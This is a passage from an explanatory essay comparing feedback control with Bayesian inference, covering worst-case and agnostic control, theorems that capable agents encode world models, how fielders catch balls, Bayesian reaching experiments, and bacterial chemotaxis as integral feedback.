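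Engineers' simpler remedy for Doyle's problem is to design the filter for more noise than they think there is. Lee and colleagues note that this "fictitious noise" makes the controller robust but also makes it perform somewhat worse when the model is accurate. A Bayesian could defend the noise as a crude way to allow for doubts about m. But the designer adds as much noise as the margins require, and that amount need not match anyone's actual doubts.

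### Designing for the worst case

A more general reply is that designing for the worst case can amount to Bayesian design with a particular prior. Suppose the engineer knows only that g for the rod machine is either 1/2 or 2, and must choose one fixed K. The earlier formula for the mean of z² still applies, with gK in place of K. For q = 1 and r = 2, the original K of 0.5 gives a mean of 2.57 if g is 1/2, and 3.00 if g is 2. The worst-case choice is K = 0.46, which gives 2.71 in both cases, because every other gain does worse in at least one of them.

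A Bayesian who had to choose a fixed K would also choose 0.46, given a prior of about 38% for g = 2 and 62% for g = 1/2. This is the least favourable prior, the one under which the lowest achievable expected cost is highest. The engineer doesn't have to believe it. We find it by working out which probabilities would make 0.46 the best gain, just as we use the complete class theorem to find a prior for an admissible rule.

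The match also depends on allowing only fixed gains. A Bayesian with this prior who could use any policy would work out g from the readings and adjust K. The prior therefore explains the value 0.46 but not the decision to keep it fixed. Worst-case design doesn't always lead to a fixed rule either. In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), the sign of the plant's response is unknown, and the best worst-case controller adds a random component to its output when it needs to learn more.

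Robustness can also enter through the utilities. A risk-sensitive controller minimizes

(1/θ)·ln E[exp(θ × cost)]

where a larger θ gives more weight to very bad outcomes. Suppose one controller always costs 3, and another costs 2 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The second has the lower expected cost, 2.8. But with θ = 0.5, its risk-sensitive cost is 5.7, so the first controller is better.

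The formula has an exact second reading as a worst case. It equals the highest value, over all alternative probability distributions Q, of

(expected cost under Q) − D/θ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the original distribution P. In the example, the worst Q raises the probability of the bad outcome from 10% to 86%. For linear plants with normal noise and quadratic costs, the risk-sensitive controller also keeps the effect of any disturbance below a set limit, which is a standard problem in robust control.

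Like the PI controller, the cautious controller fits two different agents, one with ordinary beliefs and a strong dislike of large costs, and another with pessimistic beliefs and ordinary costs.

### Control with no assumed prior

The most striking result of this kind concerns a controller whose designer assumes no prior at all. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal agnostic control of unknown linear dynamics in a bounded parameter range*, consider a particle at position q that follows

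dq = (a·q + u)·dt + dW

where dW is random noise. The cost is the total of q² + u² up to a fixed time T. The controller knows only that a lies between −a_max and a_max. One motivating case is a pilot who has to land an aircraft that has just lost a wing, with no time to wait for a learning method to settle down.

Without a prior there is no overall expected cost, so they use regret. For each value of a, this is the strategy's expected cost minus that of the best strategy for someone who knows a. The aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible. Their theorem is that there is a prior, concentrated on a finite set E of values, with two properties:

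- The best strategy under this prior has its maximum regret at exactly the values in E.
- No other strategy has a lower maximum regret.

The second property follows from the first. No rival strategy has a lower expected cost under the prior, so any rival costs at least as much for at least one value in E. The original strategy's regret is at its maximum there, so the rival's maximum regret is at least as high. *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a plant with unknown drift and solves for a prior that makes the regret constant.

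The hard part is proving that a suitable prior exists. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024) outline the proof in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*. They start with a finite set of possible values of a and represent each strategy by its expected cost at each value. The prior then comes from the same geometry as for the heating policies. They then take finer and finer sets of values. The result depends on an unproved assumption, supported by their numerical simulations, about the solutions of a differential equation, and it covers only one dimension and one unknown parameter. If the unknown is the sign of the controller's own effect, they have only conjectures. One is that no best strategy exists, because an infinitely strong push would reveal the sign at once.

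The resulting controller learns. Besides the position and the time, it keeps two running totals, which are all it needs to compute a posterior for a. The theorem therefore supports the Bayesian view in one respect, because someone who refuses to assume a prior and cares only about the worst case still ends up using Bayes' rule.

It gives much less support to the claim that the controller succeeds because its prior is reasonable. Carruth and colleagues write that the designer should "pretend to believe" the constructed prior, while knowing nothing about a except its limits. The prior can change with the starting position, the time T and whether regret is measured as a difference or a ratio. A belief about the aircraft would not normally change because the flight was going to last longer. Carruth and colleagues also adjust the prior to fit the regret. They guess a finite set of values for a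 and their probabilities, compute the best strategy, and check which values of a give the highest regret. If those values don't match the set, they change the prior and try again.

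## When does a wider range of tasks require a model?

A thermostat can follow a fixed rule partly because it has only one task. It never has to estimate, for example, how long the house will take to warm up. John Wentworth, who criticised the good regulator theorem, also repaired it by considering a regulator that may face different tasks. Such a regulator has to store something like a posterior if it must record what it has seen before it knows which task it will face. Later theorems apply similar reasoning to agents that face many environments or many goals.

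### A memory for several tasks

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the regulator first makes an observation X, which is evidence about the system's state S, and stores a summary of X, called M. It then makes a second observation, Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, meaning which actions are good in which states. The regulator chooses its action using only M and Y.

Suppose the agent that suspected an open window watches the room for two ten-minute periods and notes whether the temperature falls in each. With the same probabilities as before, its posterior depends only on the number of falls.

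| Falls | Probability of an open window | High heat? (best above 25%) | Check the windows? (best above 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| One, in either period | 20% | No | Yes |
| None | 0.3% | No | No |

If the agent only ever has to set the heat, one bit of memory is enough to record whether there were two falls or fewer. Now suppose a storm warning may arrive instead, and the agent must decide whether to send someone to check the windows. A check costs 1 and a window left open in the storm costs 10, so a check is worthwhile if the probability of an open window is above 10%. Since the agent doesn't know which decision is coming, its memory needs three values, one for each posterior. It doesn't need to record when a single fall happened, because the posterior is 20% either way.

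The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations give the same posterior, the same actions are best in every game, so the smallest sufficient memory stores the same value for both. If they give different posteriors, an optimal regulator must store different values, provided that the best action differs in at least one possible game. M therefore differs between two observations exactly when their posteriors differ. The theorem requires optimal decisions, two rounds of information, the smallest sufficient memory, and a rich enough set of games.

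The stored values don't have to be probabilities. If a fall had a probability of 0.8 with a window open and 0.2 with the windows shut, the posteriors would be 80%, 20% and 1.5%, but the same three stored values would lead to the same decisions. An engineer who opened the device would find a three-way switch, and could not work out a posterior from it without knowing how likely each observation was.

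The theorem does not apply to a proportional controller because the temperature reading it needs is still available when it acts. The householder can change the controller's task at any time by turning the dial, but the controller only compares the new setting with the current temperature and does not need earlier readings.

### Adapting to many environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to do well after almost any change to its environment. They describe the environment as a network of causes and effects. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some of the network's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent is told which intervention has taken place and must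 choose a policy without further training.

Suppose we know the utility function and the agent's optimal policy under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. By the theorem, for almost all such tasks, we can then reconstruct the causal network and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent's expected utility is up to δ below the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy under any of these interventions or mixtures.

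The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Let p be the unknown probability that a window is open in mild weather. We tell the agent that an experimenter has made the weather mild with probability q, and has otherwise shut every window. The probability of an open window is then q·p, and with the earlier utilities, high heat is better when q·p exceeds 1/4. If the agent switches to high heat at q = 0.5, p must be 0.5. If we repeat this with cold weather and the agent switches at q = 0.83, the probability of an open window in cold weather is 0.3. The two probabilities differ, so the agent's choices of heat are enough to show us that the weather affects the windows.

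Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model. But they use "robust" more strictly than engineers do. An engineer might accept the rod controller's worse performance when the dial was twice as strong as its designer assumed. Their theorem concerns agents that stay close to the best possible performance after every local intervention. They point out that a looser standard makes some causal relations impossible to recover.

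The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables on which its utility depends. This excludes most control tasks, including a thermostat's, since the heater changes the temperature that the householder cares about. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. The technical term for this case is mediation, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, according to its title, extends the result "even under mediation".

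### Reaching many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and every state can be reached from every other by some series of actions. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

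The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose a heater lights with an unknown probability p each time the agent presses the ignition. We give the agent a goal that it can reach either by pressing button A and then having the heater light at most k times in ten attempts, or by pressing button B and then having it light more than k times. An optimal agent presses B when k is small and A when k is large, switching at the median number of successes. If the smallest k at which it presses A is 7, p must lie between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow this range.

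Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21. For P = 0.7, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Agent's success, relative to the best possible | Goals up to depth 21 | Goals up to depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| At least 10% | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode fairly accurate probabilities if it meets this standard on long enough goals. It only has to meet the standard on either-or goals like the one with the heater, because the proof uses no others.

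Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low.

Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged one. If draughts and open windows always occur together, an agent can plan without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone starts blocking draughts.

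### Goals one step deep

For n = 1 the formula gives no limit on the error, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. They consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of reaching one of a given set of states with its next action, and show that its policy puts no bounds on any transition probability.

This is because such an agent only has to rank its actions. If turning on the heater gives a 90% chance of a warm room at the next step and leaving it off gives 60%, the agent turns it on. It would do the same if the chances were 20% and 10%. We can't even rule out from the policy alone that all actions have the same effect, since every policy would then be optimal.

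An ordinary thermostat is much like this agent. Its task lasts all winter, but it can succeed by repeatedly choosing whether the temperature should go up or down. For that it needs only the sign of k. This works less well when corrections take effect late, because the next reading no longer reflects the latest action. For long delays, engineers turn to the Smith predictor, which contains a model.

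Suppose a householder can ask a thermostat for any temperature by any deadline, and the thermostat must start heating as late as possible. If it starts two hours before the deadline for a rise of four degrees and three hours before for a rise of six, we can infer from its timing that the house warms by two degrees an hour. A thermostat that met every such request would have to encode the warming rate somehow, but an ordinary thermostat works without this information.

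### Prediction as a choice between two bets

The 2025 theorem requires that the agent achieve a minimum level of success on every goal, follow a policy with no randomness, and observe the environment fully. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops all three requirements by turning prediction into a choice between two bets, L and R, exactly one of which wins.

Let u be the probability that L wins, and let m = |u − ½| be the margin, which measures how far the odds are from even. Let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse bet. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success, is

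δ = w·4m / (1 + 2m)

If L wins 80% of the time, the margin is 0.3. An agent that chooses R one time in five then succeeds 68% of the time instead of 80%, so its regret is 0.15. Low regret therefore means the agent rarely chooses the worse bet, unless the odds are nearly even. If L wins 51% of the time, an agent that always chooses R has a regret of only about 0.04.

When the agent sees the whole environment, the bets are either-or goals about n attempts, as with the heater. Nayebi averages over all transitions and all values of k, and proves that

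average of |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c + a remainder of order 1/n

Here δ̄ is the average regret. The other two constants depend on a cut-off γ between 0 and ½, below which a margin counts as too small to be informative:

c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)]

The first term of the bound comes from the limited number of attempts and shrinks as goals get longer, while the second comes from the agent's mistakes and doesn't shrink. With γ = 0.3, n = 400 and an average regret of 0.03, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.04. Nayebi notes that goals with n = 1 don't require an accurate model, so a trivial or constant policy can be enough for immediate control.

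When the agent sees only part of the environment, it bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. Low average regret still means that the agent usually chooses correctly when the odds are clear, but its choices don't reveal the odds. It would make the same bet whether an open window was 60% or 90% likely. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the original bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the average regret on these choices. With ten lotteries and zero regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

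Nayebi's memory theorem is closest to Wentworth's. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of 80% after one and 20% after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average regret is at least 0.375. A proportional controller stores nothing, so it couldn't distinguish them. The theorem doesn't require optimal decisions or the smallest possible memory. But it shows only that the memory must distinguish the two histories, not that it must hold a posterior.

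One can object that these tasks already test prediction, so of course an agent needs predictions to pass them. But the theorem also limits how inaccurate those predictions can be for a given level of regret. Nayebi agrees that what an agent must represent depends on the tests, and that it need not make distinctions that its goals never test.

Other researchers extended the 2025 theorem in 2026. As its title indicates, Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that observe only part of their environment, though according to Nayebi the agents still fully observe their goals. Khetarpal and colleagues study partial world models in large language models.

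Harwood, Faustino and Altair measure the connection between a policy and its environment in bits, in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026). With N states and A actions, there are Aᴺ policies without randomness, so such a policy can carry at most N·log₂A bits about its environment. For an on/off rule covering ten temperatures, the limit is 10 bits. If the rule has a single threshold, only 11 rules are possible, and the limit falls to about 3.5 bits.

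### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly says that a version of the older theorem, in which the regulator sees only part of the system, describes how a good regulator behaves, not how it works inside. The meaning of "model" is again part of the problem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

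Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite both earlier theorems to support their view that agents need world models, so they consider the objection that an agent could instead look up each action in a stored table. They reply that in a complex environment the table would be impossibly large, so the agent must encode how each feature of a situation affects the value of its actions.

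The random environment with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For either-or goals with 50 attempts, k can take 51 values, so a table of first moves needs up to 2,000 × 51 = 102,000 entries. A designer could shorten the table by storing, for each transition, only the value of k at which the agent switches its first move. But dividing those values by 50 gives estimates of the transition probabilities, so the shorter table is effectively a model of the environment.

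If the range of tasks is narrow, the table can stay small without becoming a model. For example, if householders could ask for only five temperature rises, the thermostat could store five starting times that someone had found by trial and error.

Researchers have to look inside an agent, not just observe its behavior, to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity contained a representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

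The size of the model also depends on which actions it has to cover. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a hidden switch that an agent can either reset at random or hold in place, with a noisy reading after each action. A model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states, because longer and longer holds keep producing new posteriors. A controller with three internal states that always resets after one or two holds produces only finitely many posteriors, so a finite model is enough as long as the controller never has to act differently.

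The recovered models have one advantage over the beliefs that an observer can attribute to any working controller, which is that the method for recovering them can fail. Richens and colleagues note that the classical theorems of decision theory may let us assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts at random, in any environment. Their own method must produce the true transition probabilities to within a stated error, and it always fails to do so for optimal one-step agents.

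According to these theorems, whether an agent needs a model depends largely on the range of tasks and the standard of success. The theorems don't show whether the agent must revise its model. Richens and colleagues write that a capable agent "must have learned" one, but their proof uses only the finished policy, and it would work equally well if a designer had calculated that policy and installed it. The transition probabilities in their environments never change, so the policy never has to change either. A thermostat that met every deadline would encode how fast the house warms, but if the owner then insulated the loft, it would start the heating too early every morning until someone corrected the warming rate.

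## What do people, animals and bacteria do?

Kennaway asked in 2009 whether Bayesian processes have anything to do with how brains work. One reader answered that they do, in the way that differential equations have something to do with catching a ball. The reader argued that a brain that keeps its beliefs reasonable must get roughly the results Bayes' rule would give, but its mechanism need not resemble the calculation. Kennaway replied that catching a ball is a control task, and that fielders can do it without predicting where the ball will land.

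### Running to catch a ball

Predicting where the ball will land looks difficult. According to *Embodied Heuristics*, a fielder would have to estimate the ball's initial speed and angle and know its mass and the friction of the air, and even then the formula would ignore wind and spin. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a rule that uses none of these quantities. The fielder watches the ball's angle of elevation, α, and runs so that tan α rises at a constant rate. If tan α starts to rise faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run backwards. If the rise slows, the fielder should run forwards.

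To see why this works, suppose that the ball leaves the bat at eye level, stays up for a time T and meets no air resistance. At time t its height above eye level is ½·g·t·(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If D is the horizontal distance between the ball and the fielder, then

tan α = g·t·(T − t) / (2D)

A fielder who keeps tan α equal to s·t, for some constant s, therefore has

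D = g·(T − t) / (2s)

This distance shrinks to zero exactly when the ball comes down. The result holds for any s, and the fielder doesn't need to know g, T or D.

For a ball that stays up for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the batter, fielders who stand still see the following:

| Fielder's position | tan α after 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m from the batter (ball lands behind) | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
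| 60 m from the batter | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 70 m from the batter (ball lands in front) | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

In control terms, the fielder controls the acceleration of tan α, with a reference of zero. A gust that carries the ball further makes tan α accelerate, so the fielder can oppose the gust's effect without sensing the wind, much as people did in the cursor-tracking task. For balls hit to one side, the fielder can also run so that the ball's compass direction stays constant. Kennaway described a simpler version, in which the fielder keeps both the compass direction and the elevation constant. The ball then comes straight at the moving fielder, but this method can't work from the start of the flight, when the elevation is close to zero.

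### Altering the ball's flight

A fielder who predicts the landing point and one who follows Chapman's rule often run along similar paths. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, distinguished between these strategies by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams wore headsets and ran after simulated balls in a space 40 feet (12 metres) square, while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves (Brown University, 2010).

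Some of the balls came down in a straight line instead of a curve, which no real ball would do. The players adjusted at once, and even caught the ball. Warren explained in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010) that players who had worked out the landing point from the first part of the flight would not have reacted to the change. The players also made no sideways adjustments, which counts against a rival rule, the linear optical trajectory. Under that rule, fielders run so that the ball's image moves along a straight line, which ties their sideways movement to their movement forwards and backwards.

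These behavioural results rule out a prediction made once and never revised. A fielder could still be continually revising a prediction, as the Bayesian agent did for the rods, because such a fielder would also react when the flight changed.

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) tested a model of this kind. The model combines what the fielder sees with the ball's known size and the strength of gravity to estimate the landing point and the time left, then updates both estimates during the run. When gravity is normal, this model and Chapman's rule predict almost the same paths, even in Fink and colleagues' experiment. To tell the two apart, Aguado and López-Moliner made simulated gravity 10% stronger or weaker than on Earth. They analysed data from 11 people, who each tried to intercept 900 balls. The balls came from 40 metres away, stayed in the air for about 3.5 seconds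 and landed 3 metres from where the person started.

When simulated gravity was stronger than normal, Chapman's rule predicted that people would move forward, but their paths bent away from the ball. The predictive model implies this bend if people partly assumed normal gravity and so overestimated the time left. The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81. With gravity 10% stronger than normal, that mixture overestimates a flight of 3.5 seconds by only about 0.06 seconds. Chapman's rule couldn't reproduce the pattern even when Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable parameters.

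The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it had come down. Here the weight on Earth's gravity was about 0.5. A Bayesian would also rely more on prior knowledge once the ball was out of sight. But Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that the "prior" describes a regularity of the environment, and that the brain need not store it as a probability distribution or apply Bayes' rule. Their evidence again comes from behaviour. The task may also have encouraged prediction more than a ball game does, because people knew the ball would vanish and never learned whether they had reached the right place.

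People probably use both feedback and prediction. In *Catching What We Can't See*, participants used a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls, some of which became weightless or unusually heavy on the way down. Their movements showed a mixture of feedback and prediction when the ball stayed visible. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* reports that they relied mostly on prediction when the ball was hidden before landing. In that case, participants who had not already watched the altered flights made the errors expected if they assumed normal gravity.

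A fielder can use Chapman's rule to decide how to run, but not to judge whether the ball is within reach. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017), Postma, Smith and colleagues asked whether the rule could also explain this judgement once a fielder's limits on speed and acceleration were included. They concluded that people judge it in some other way. The rule can also mislead. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) analyses very high balls that spin so fast that their paths loop or sharply reverse near the top. Even professionals run back and forth under these balls, as they would if they were following a visual rule that suits ordinary ones. But like the thermostat beside the candle, they might instead be using a model that leaves out the cause of the trouble, in this case the spin.

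### Chapman's rule as an optimal policy

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated an agent that predicts the ball's flight and plans its run under uncertainty, and checked whether the run obeyed the simple rules. The agent's beliefs about the ball and itself form a normal distribution, which it updates with a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. It plans a run that brings it close to the ball with little effort and little remaining uncertainty, takes one step, looks again and replans. It sees best in the direction of its gaze and runs more slowly backwards than forwards.

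When a ball travelled 15 metres in three seconds and the agent started about 6 metres from the landing point, tan α rose at a constant rate and the ball's compass direction stayed within about five degrees of a constant value. The agent had no instruction to keep the rate or the direction constant. Both patterns also appeared when the researchers doubled all the distances.

They disappeared when the ball was too far away to reach by running backwards or sideways. The agent then turned its back on the ball, ran to where it expected the ball to land, and looked round again near the end. Some real fielders do this too. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays ran to the fence with his back to the ball and caught it over his shoulder. Chapman's rule can't guide that part of the run, because the fielder can't see the ball.

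Belousov and colleagues then varied the agent's reaction time and the unpredictability of the ball's flight. The agent ran straight for the expected landing point when its reactions were slow and the ball was predictable. It kept turning round to look when the ball was unpredictable, and it missed when its reactions were very slow and the ball was very unpredictable. An outfielder has about three seconds and a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, so there is plenty of time for feedback. The catcher behind the batter has only a fraction of a second, so the ball would arrive before a correction took effect.

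As with the rod controller, but in a more complicated setting, a simple rule and a Bayesian calculation lead to the same actions. The paths of fielders who can watch the ball throughout are therefore poor evidence for either. The simulation used no new data from people, so it can't show which mechanism they use. Calling the agent "optimal" also slightly overstates the result, because the agent plans as if each future glimpse will show exactly what it expects, which keeps the calculation manageable, and the researchers had to add the penalty for uncertainty during the run by hand.

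### Reaching with a blurred view

An outfielder can usually keep correcting errors until the end. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert limited the feedback that makes this possible in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004). People reached for a target without seeing their hand, which was represented by a cursor. In each trial the computer shifted the cursor sideways by a different amount, with an average of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The cursor appeared only briefly, about halfway through the reach. It was sharp in some trials, blurred in others and absent in the rest. People had to correct for the shift during the remainder of the movement.

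A Bayesian who sees a shift of x centimetres would estimate the true shift as

1 + K·(x − 1), where K = 0.25 / (0.25 + r)

Here 0.25 is the variance of the shifts and r is the variance of the error in seeing the cursor. If the cursor appears to be 2 cm off and the view is perfect, the estimate is 2 cm. If the blur makes r equal to 0.25, the estimate is 1.5 cm. With no view, the estimate is the average shift, 1 cm. People's corrections followed this pattern, moving closer to the average shift as the view became more blurred.

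A controller with a single fixed gain can't do this, because it corrects the same fraction of an apparent error however blurred the view is. People also couldn't have known at the start that the average shift was 1 cm. Experience changed the rule they used to turn a glimpse into a movement, so this is an example of rule updating.

However, the experiment measured only behaviour. A stored list with one gain for each degree of blur would produce the same corrections, once trial and error had set the gains. The transfer test that Maloney and Mamassian proposed for vision could be adapted to distinguish such a list from Bayesian inference. If the experimenter made the shifts more variable and let people practise only with a sharp view, a Bayesian would also correct more strongly than before for blurred cursors, whereas someone using a stored list would have to learn the new gain for each degree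 of blur separately.

Everyday movement also seems to need more than feedback. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) reviews studies of people walking over rough ground. Walkers look at the ground they will reach about 1.5 seconds later and choose flatter routes over the next five steps or so. They also take longer routes to avoid climbing over obstacles, and the extra distance they accept depends on the length of their legs. A walker who only reacted to each stumble would do none of this. The paper describes such behaviour with Bayesian models of planning. It also cites evidence that the brain's activity preserves information about uncertainty. This evidence bears more directly on Kennaway's question about mechanism, although a brain could represent uncertainty without following Bayes' rule exactly.

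### How a bacterium adapts

Biologists know the parts of a bacterium's controller in much more detail than a fielder's. *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it travels further when it is going the right way. To do this over a wide range of concentrations, it has to respond to changes in the concentration and ignore the background level.

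Its receptors switch between an active state, which promotes tumbling, and an inactive one. The cell also attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and these make them more active. Let a be the fraction of receptors that are active, L the concentration of the attractant and m the level of tagging. A standard model, leaving out a constant, is

a = 1 / (1 + exp(f))

f = N·(log L − α·m)

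dm/dt = F(a)

N and α are constants of the cell. F is positive when activity is below its resting level and negative when it is above.

With N = 6, α = 2 and a resting activity of 28%, a lasting 10% rise in concentration immediately lowers activity to about 18%, and the bacterium tumbles less. Because activity is below its resting level, the cell adds tags until α·m has risen by as much as log L did. This brings activity back to exactly 28% while the concentration is still 10% higher, which biologists call perfect adaptation.

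Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified the mechanism as integral feedback. A simple version shows why. Suppose that one enzyme adds tags at a steady rate A, while another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate B·a. Then

dm/dt = A − B·a = B·(A/B − a)

The tagging level is thus a running total of the error, with A/B as the reference, so it can settle only when the error is zero. Under the internal model principle, a controller needs such a running total to cancel constant disturbances.

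The identification also explains earlier theory and experiments by Barkai, Leibler and others, who had found that adaptation stays precise even when protein amounts and reaction speeds in the cell change greatly. In the simple version, extra enzyme changes A or B, which moves the resting level, but activity still returns exactly to the new level. This is evidence about mechanism as well as behaviour, because the running total is a chemical quantity that researchers can measure and alter.

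*E. coli* uses the loop's temporary error, which is a nuisance in a heated room, as the signal that controls tumbling. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the loop as a differentiator with a noise filter. Its output follows the rate of change in concentration, with rapid fluctuations smoothed out. Integral feedback doesn't determine how well the bacterium will navigate, though. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that it guarantees the return to resting activity but doesn't determine the effect of other features, such as the speed of adaptation.

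### The same network as a Bayesian filter

Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, started from a problem of inference. A bacterium moves along a line, either up or down a gradient, and reverses at random. From noisy readings of the concentration, it has to infer which way it is going. Let Z be the posterior probability that it is going down, the wrong way. Bayes' rule leads to

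log[(1 − Z)/Z] = K·log L − κ·μ + noise

dμ/dt = −(R/κ)·(Z − p)/[Z·(1 − Z)]

K depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise, R is the total rate of reversals, p is the long-run share of time spent going down, and κ is an arbitrary scaling constant. The term μ represents the prediction, which draws Z back towards p when no new evidence arrives.

Apart from the noise, these equations have the same form as the receptor model. The active fraction a corresponds to Z, the tagging level m to μ, and N to K. The receptors' activity can therefore be interpreted exactly as a probability, and the cell tumbles more when it is probably going the wrong way.

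Integral feedback gives perfect adaptation as long as F falls as activity rises and crosses zero at the resting level. The Bayesian reading also predicts the shape of F. With a resting level of 28%, the cell should lose tags nearly eight times as fast at an activity of 90% as at 50%, whereas the simple enzyme model above gives less than three times. Nakamura and Kobayashi found that the predicted curve fitted published measurements well, with a gentle slope around 50% and a steep fall near 100%. The curve could have failed to fit, but it had two adjustable numbers, so the result is moderate support for the Bayesian reading.

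One of those numbers, R, does not match the bacterium's surroundings. The fitted curve implies a value of about 0.034 per second, while measurements of tumbling suggest the best value is between about 0.3 and 1. The network adjusts its prediction as if conditions lasted around 30 seconds, when one to three seconds would be right. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that bacteria may tumble less in their natural surroundings than in the laboratory, or that N is really 15 to 20 instead of 6. With the other estimates unchanged, the larger N would raise R only to about 0.1. They also consider the possibility that evolution optimized the network's form but not its constants.

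The earlier paper *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* found a mismatch in the opposite direction. The bacterium's measured response was close to the optimum over about a second, but its memory then faded faster than would be best for weak signals. The optimum depends on the assumed problem. Nakamura and Kobayashi assume that reversals happen at fixed rates, but the bacterium makes progress because it tumbles less when conditions are improving.

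The integral controller and the Bayesian filter are two descriptions of the same chemistry. Biologists could not have learned which was correct by finding the enzymes, because both descriptions refer to the same enzymes. The Bayesian description explains the shape of F, and the control description explains why adaptation continues to work despite large changes in the cell's proteins.

### Does negative feedback explain set points?

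Biologists use the term homeostasis for the processes in larger organisms that keep quantities such as body temperature and blood pressure within a range. They often explain it as negative feedback around a set point, as in a thermostat. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that simple negative feedback cannot hold a quantity at a set point.

The main example is James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine spins two balls on hinged arms, and when it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. An engine that drives an extra loom needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This happens only if the arms hang lower, which requires the engine to turn more slowly. The engine therefore settles at a slightly lower speed, although textbooks often say that the governor keeps the speed constant when the load changes.

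This is the proportional droop from the heated room, and it can mislead anyone who tries to infer a set point from measurements. Someone who assumed that the room rested at its set point would infer a different set point in each kind of weather. Researchers can tell proportional from integral control by changing the load and seeing whether the quantity comes all the way back, as they did with bacteria by changing the background concentration.

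Weinberger goes further and says that integral controllers have a set point in a way that proportional ones don't. This fits the governor, which has no part corresponding to a desired speed, but it fits other systems less well. A proportional heater with a dial has a definite reference even though the room never reaches it, while the reference in the simple model of *E. coli* is only the ratio of two reaction rates. Whether a controller reaches its reference is therefore a different question from whether it stores that reference separately.

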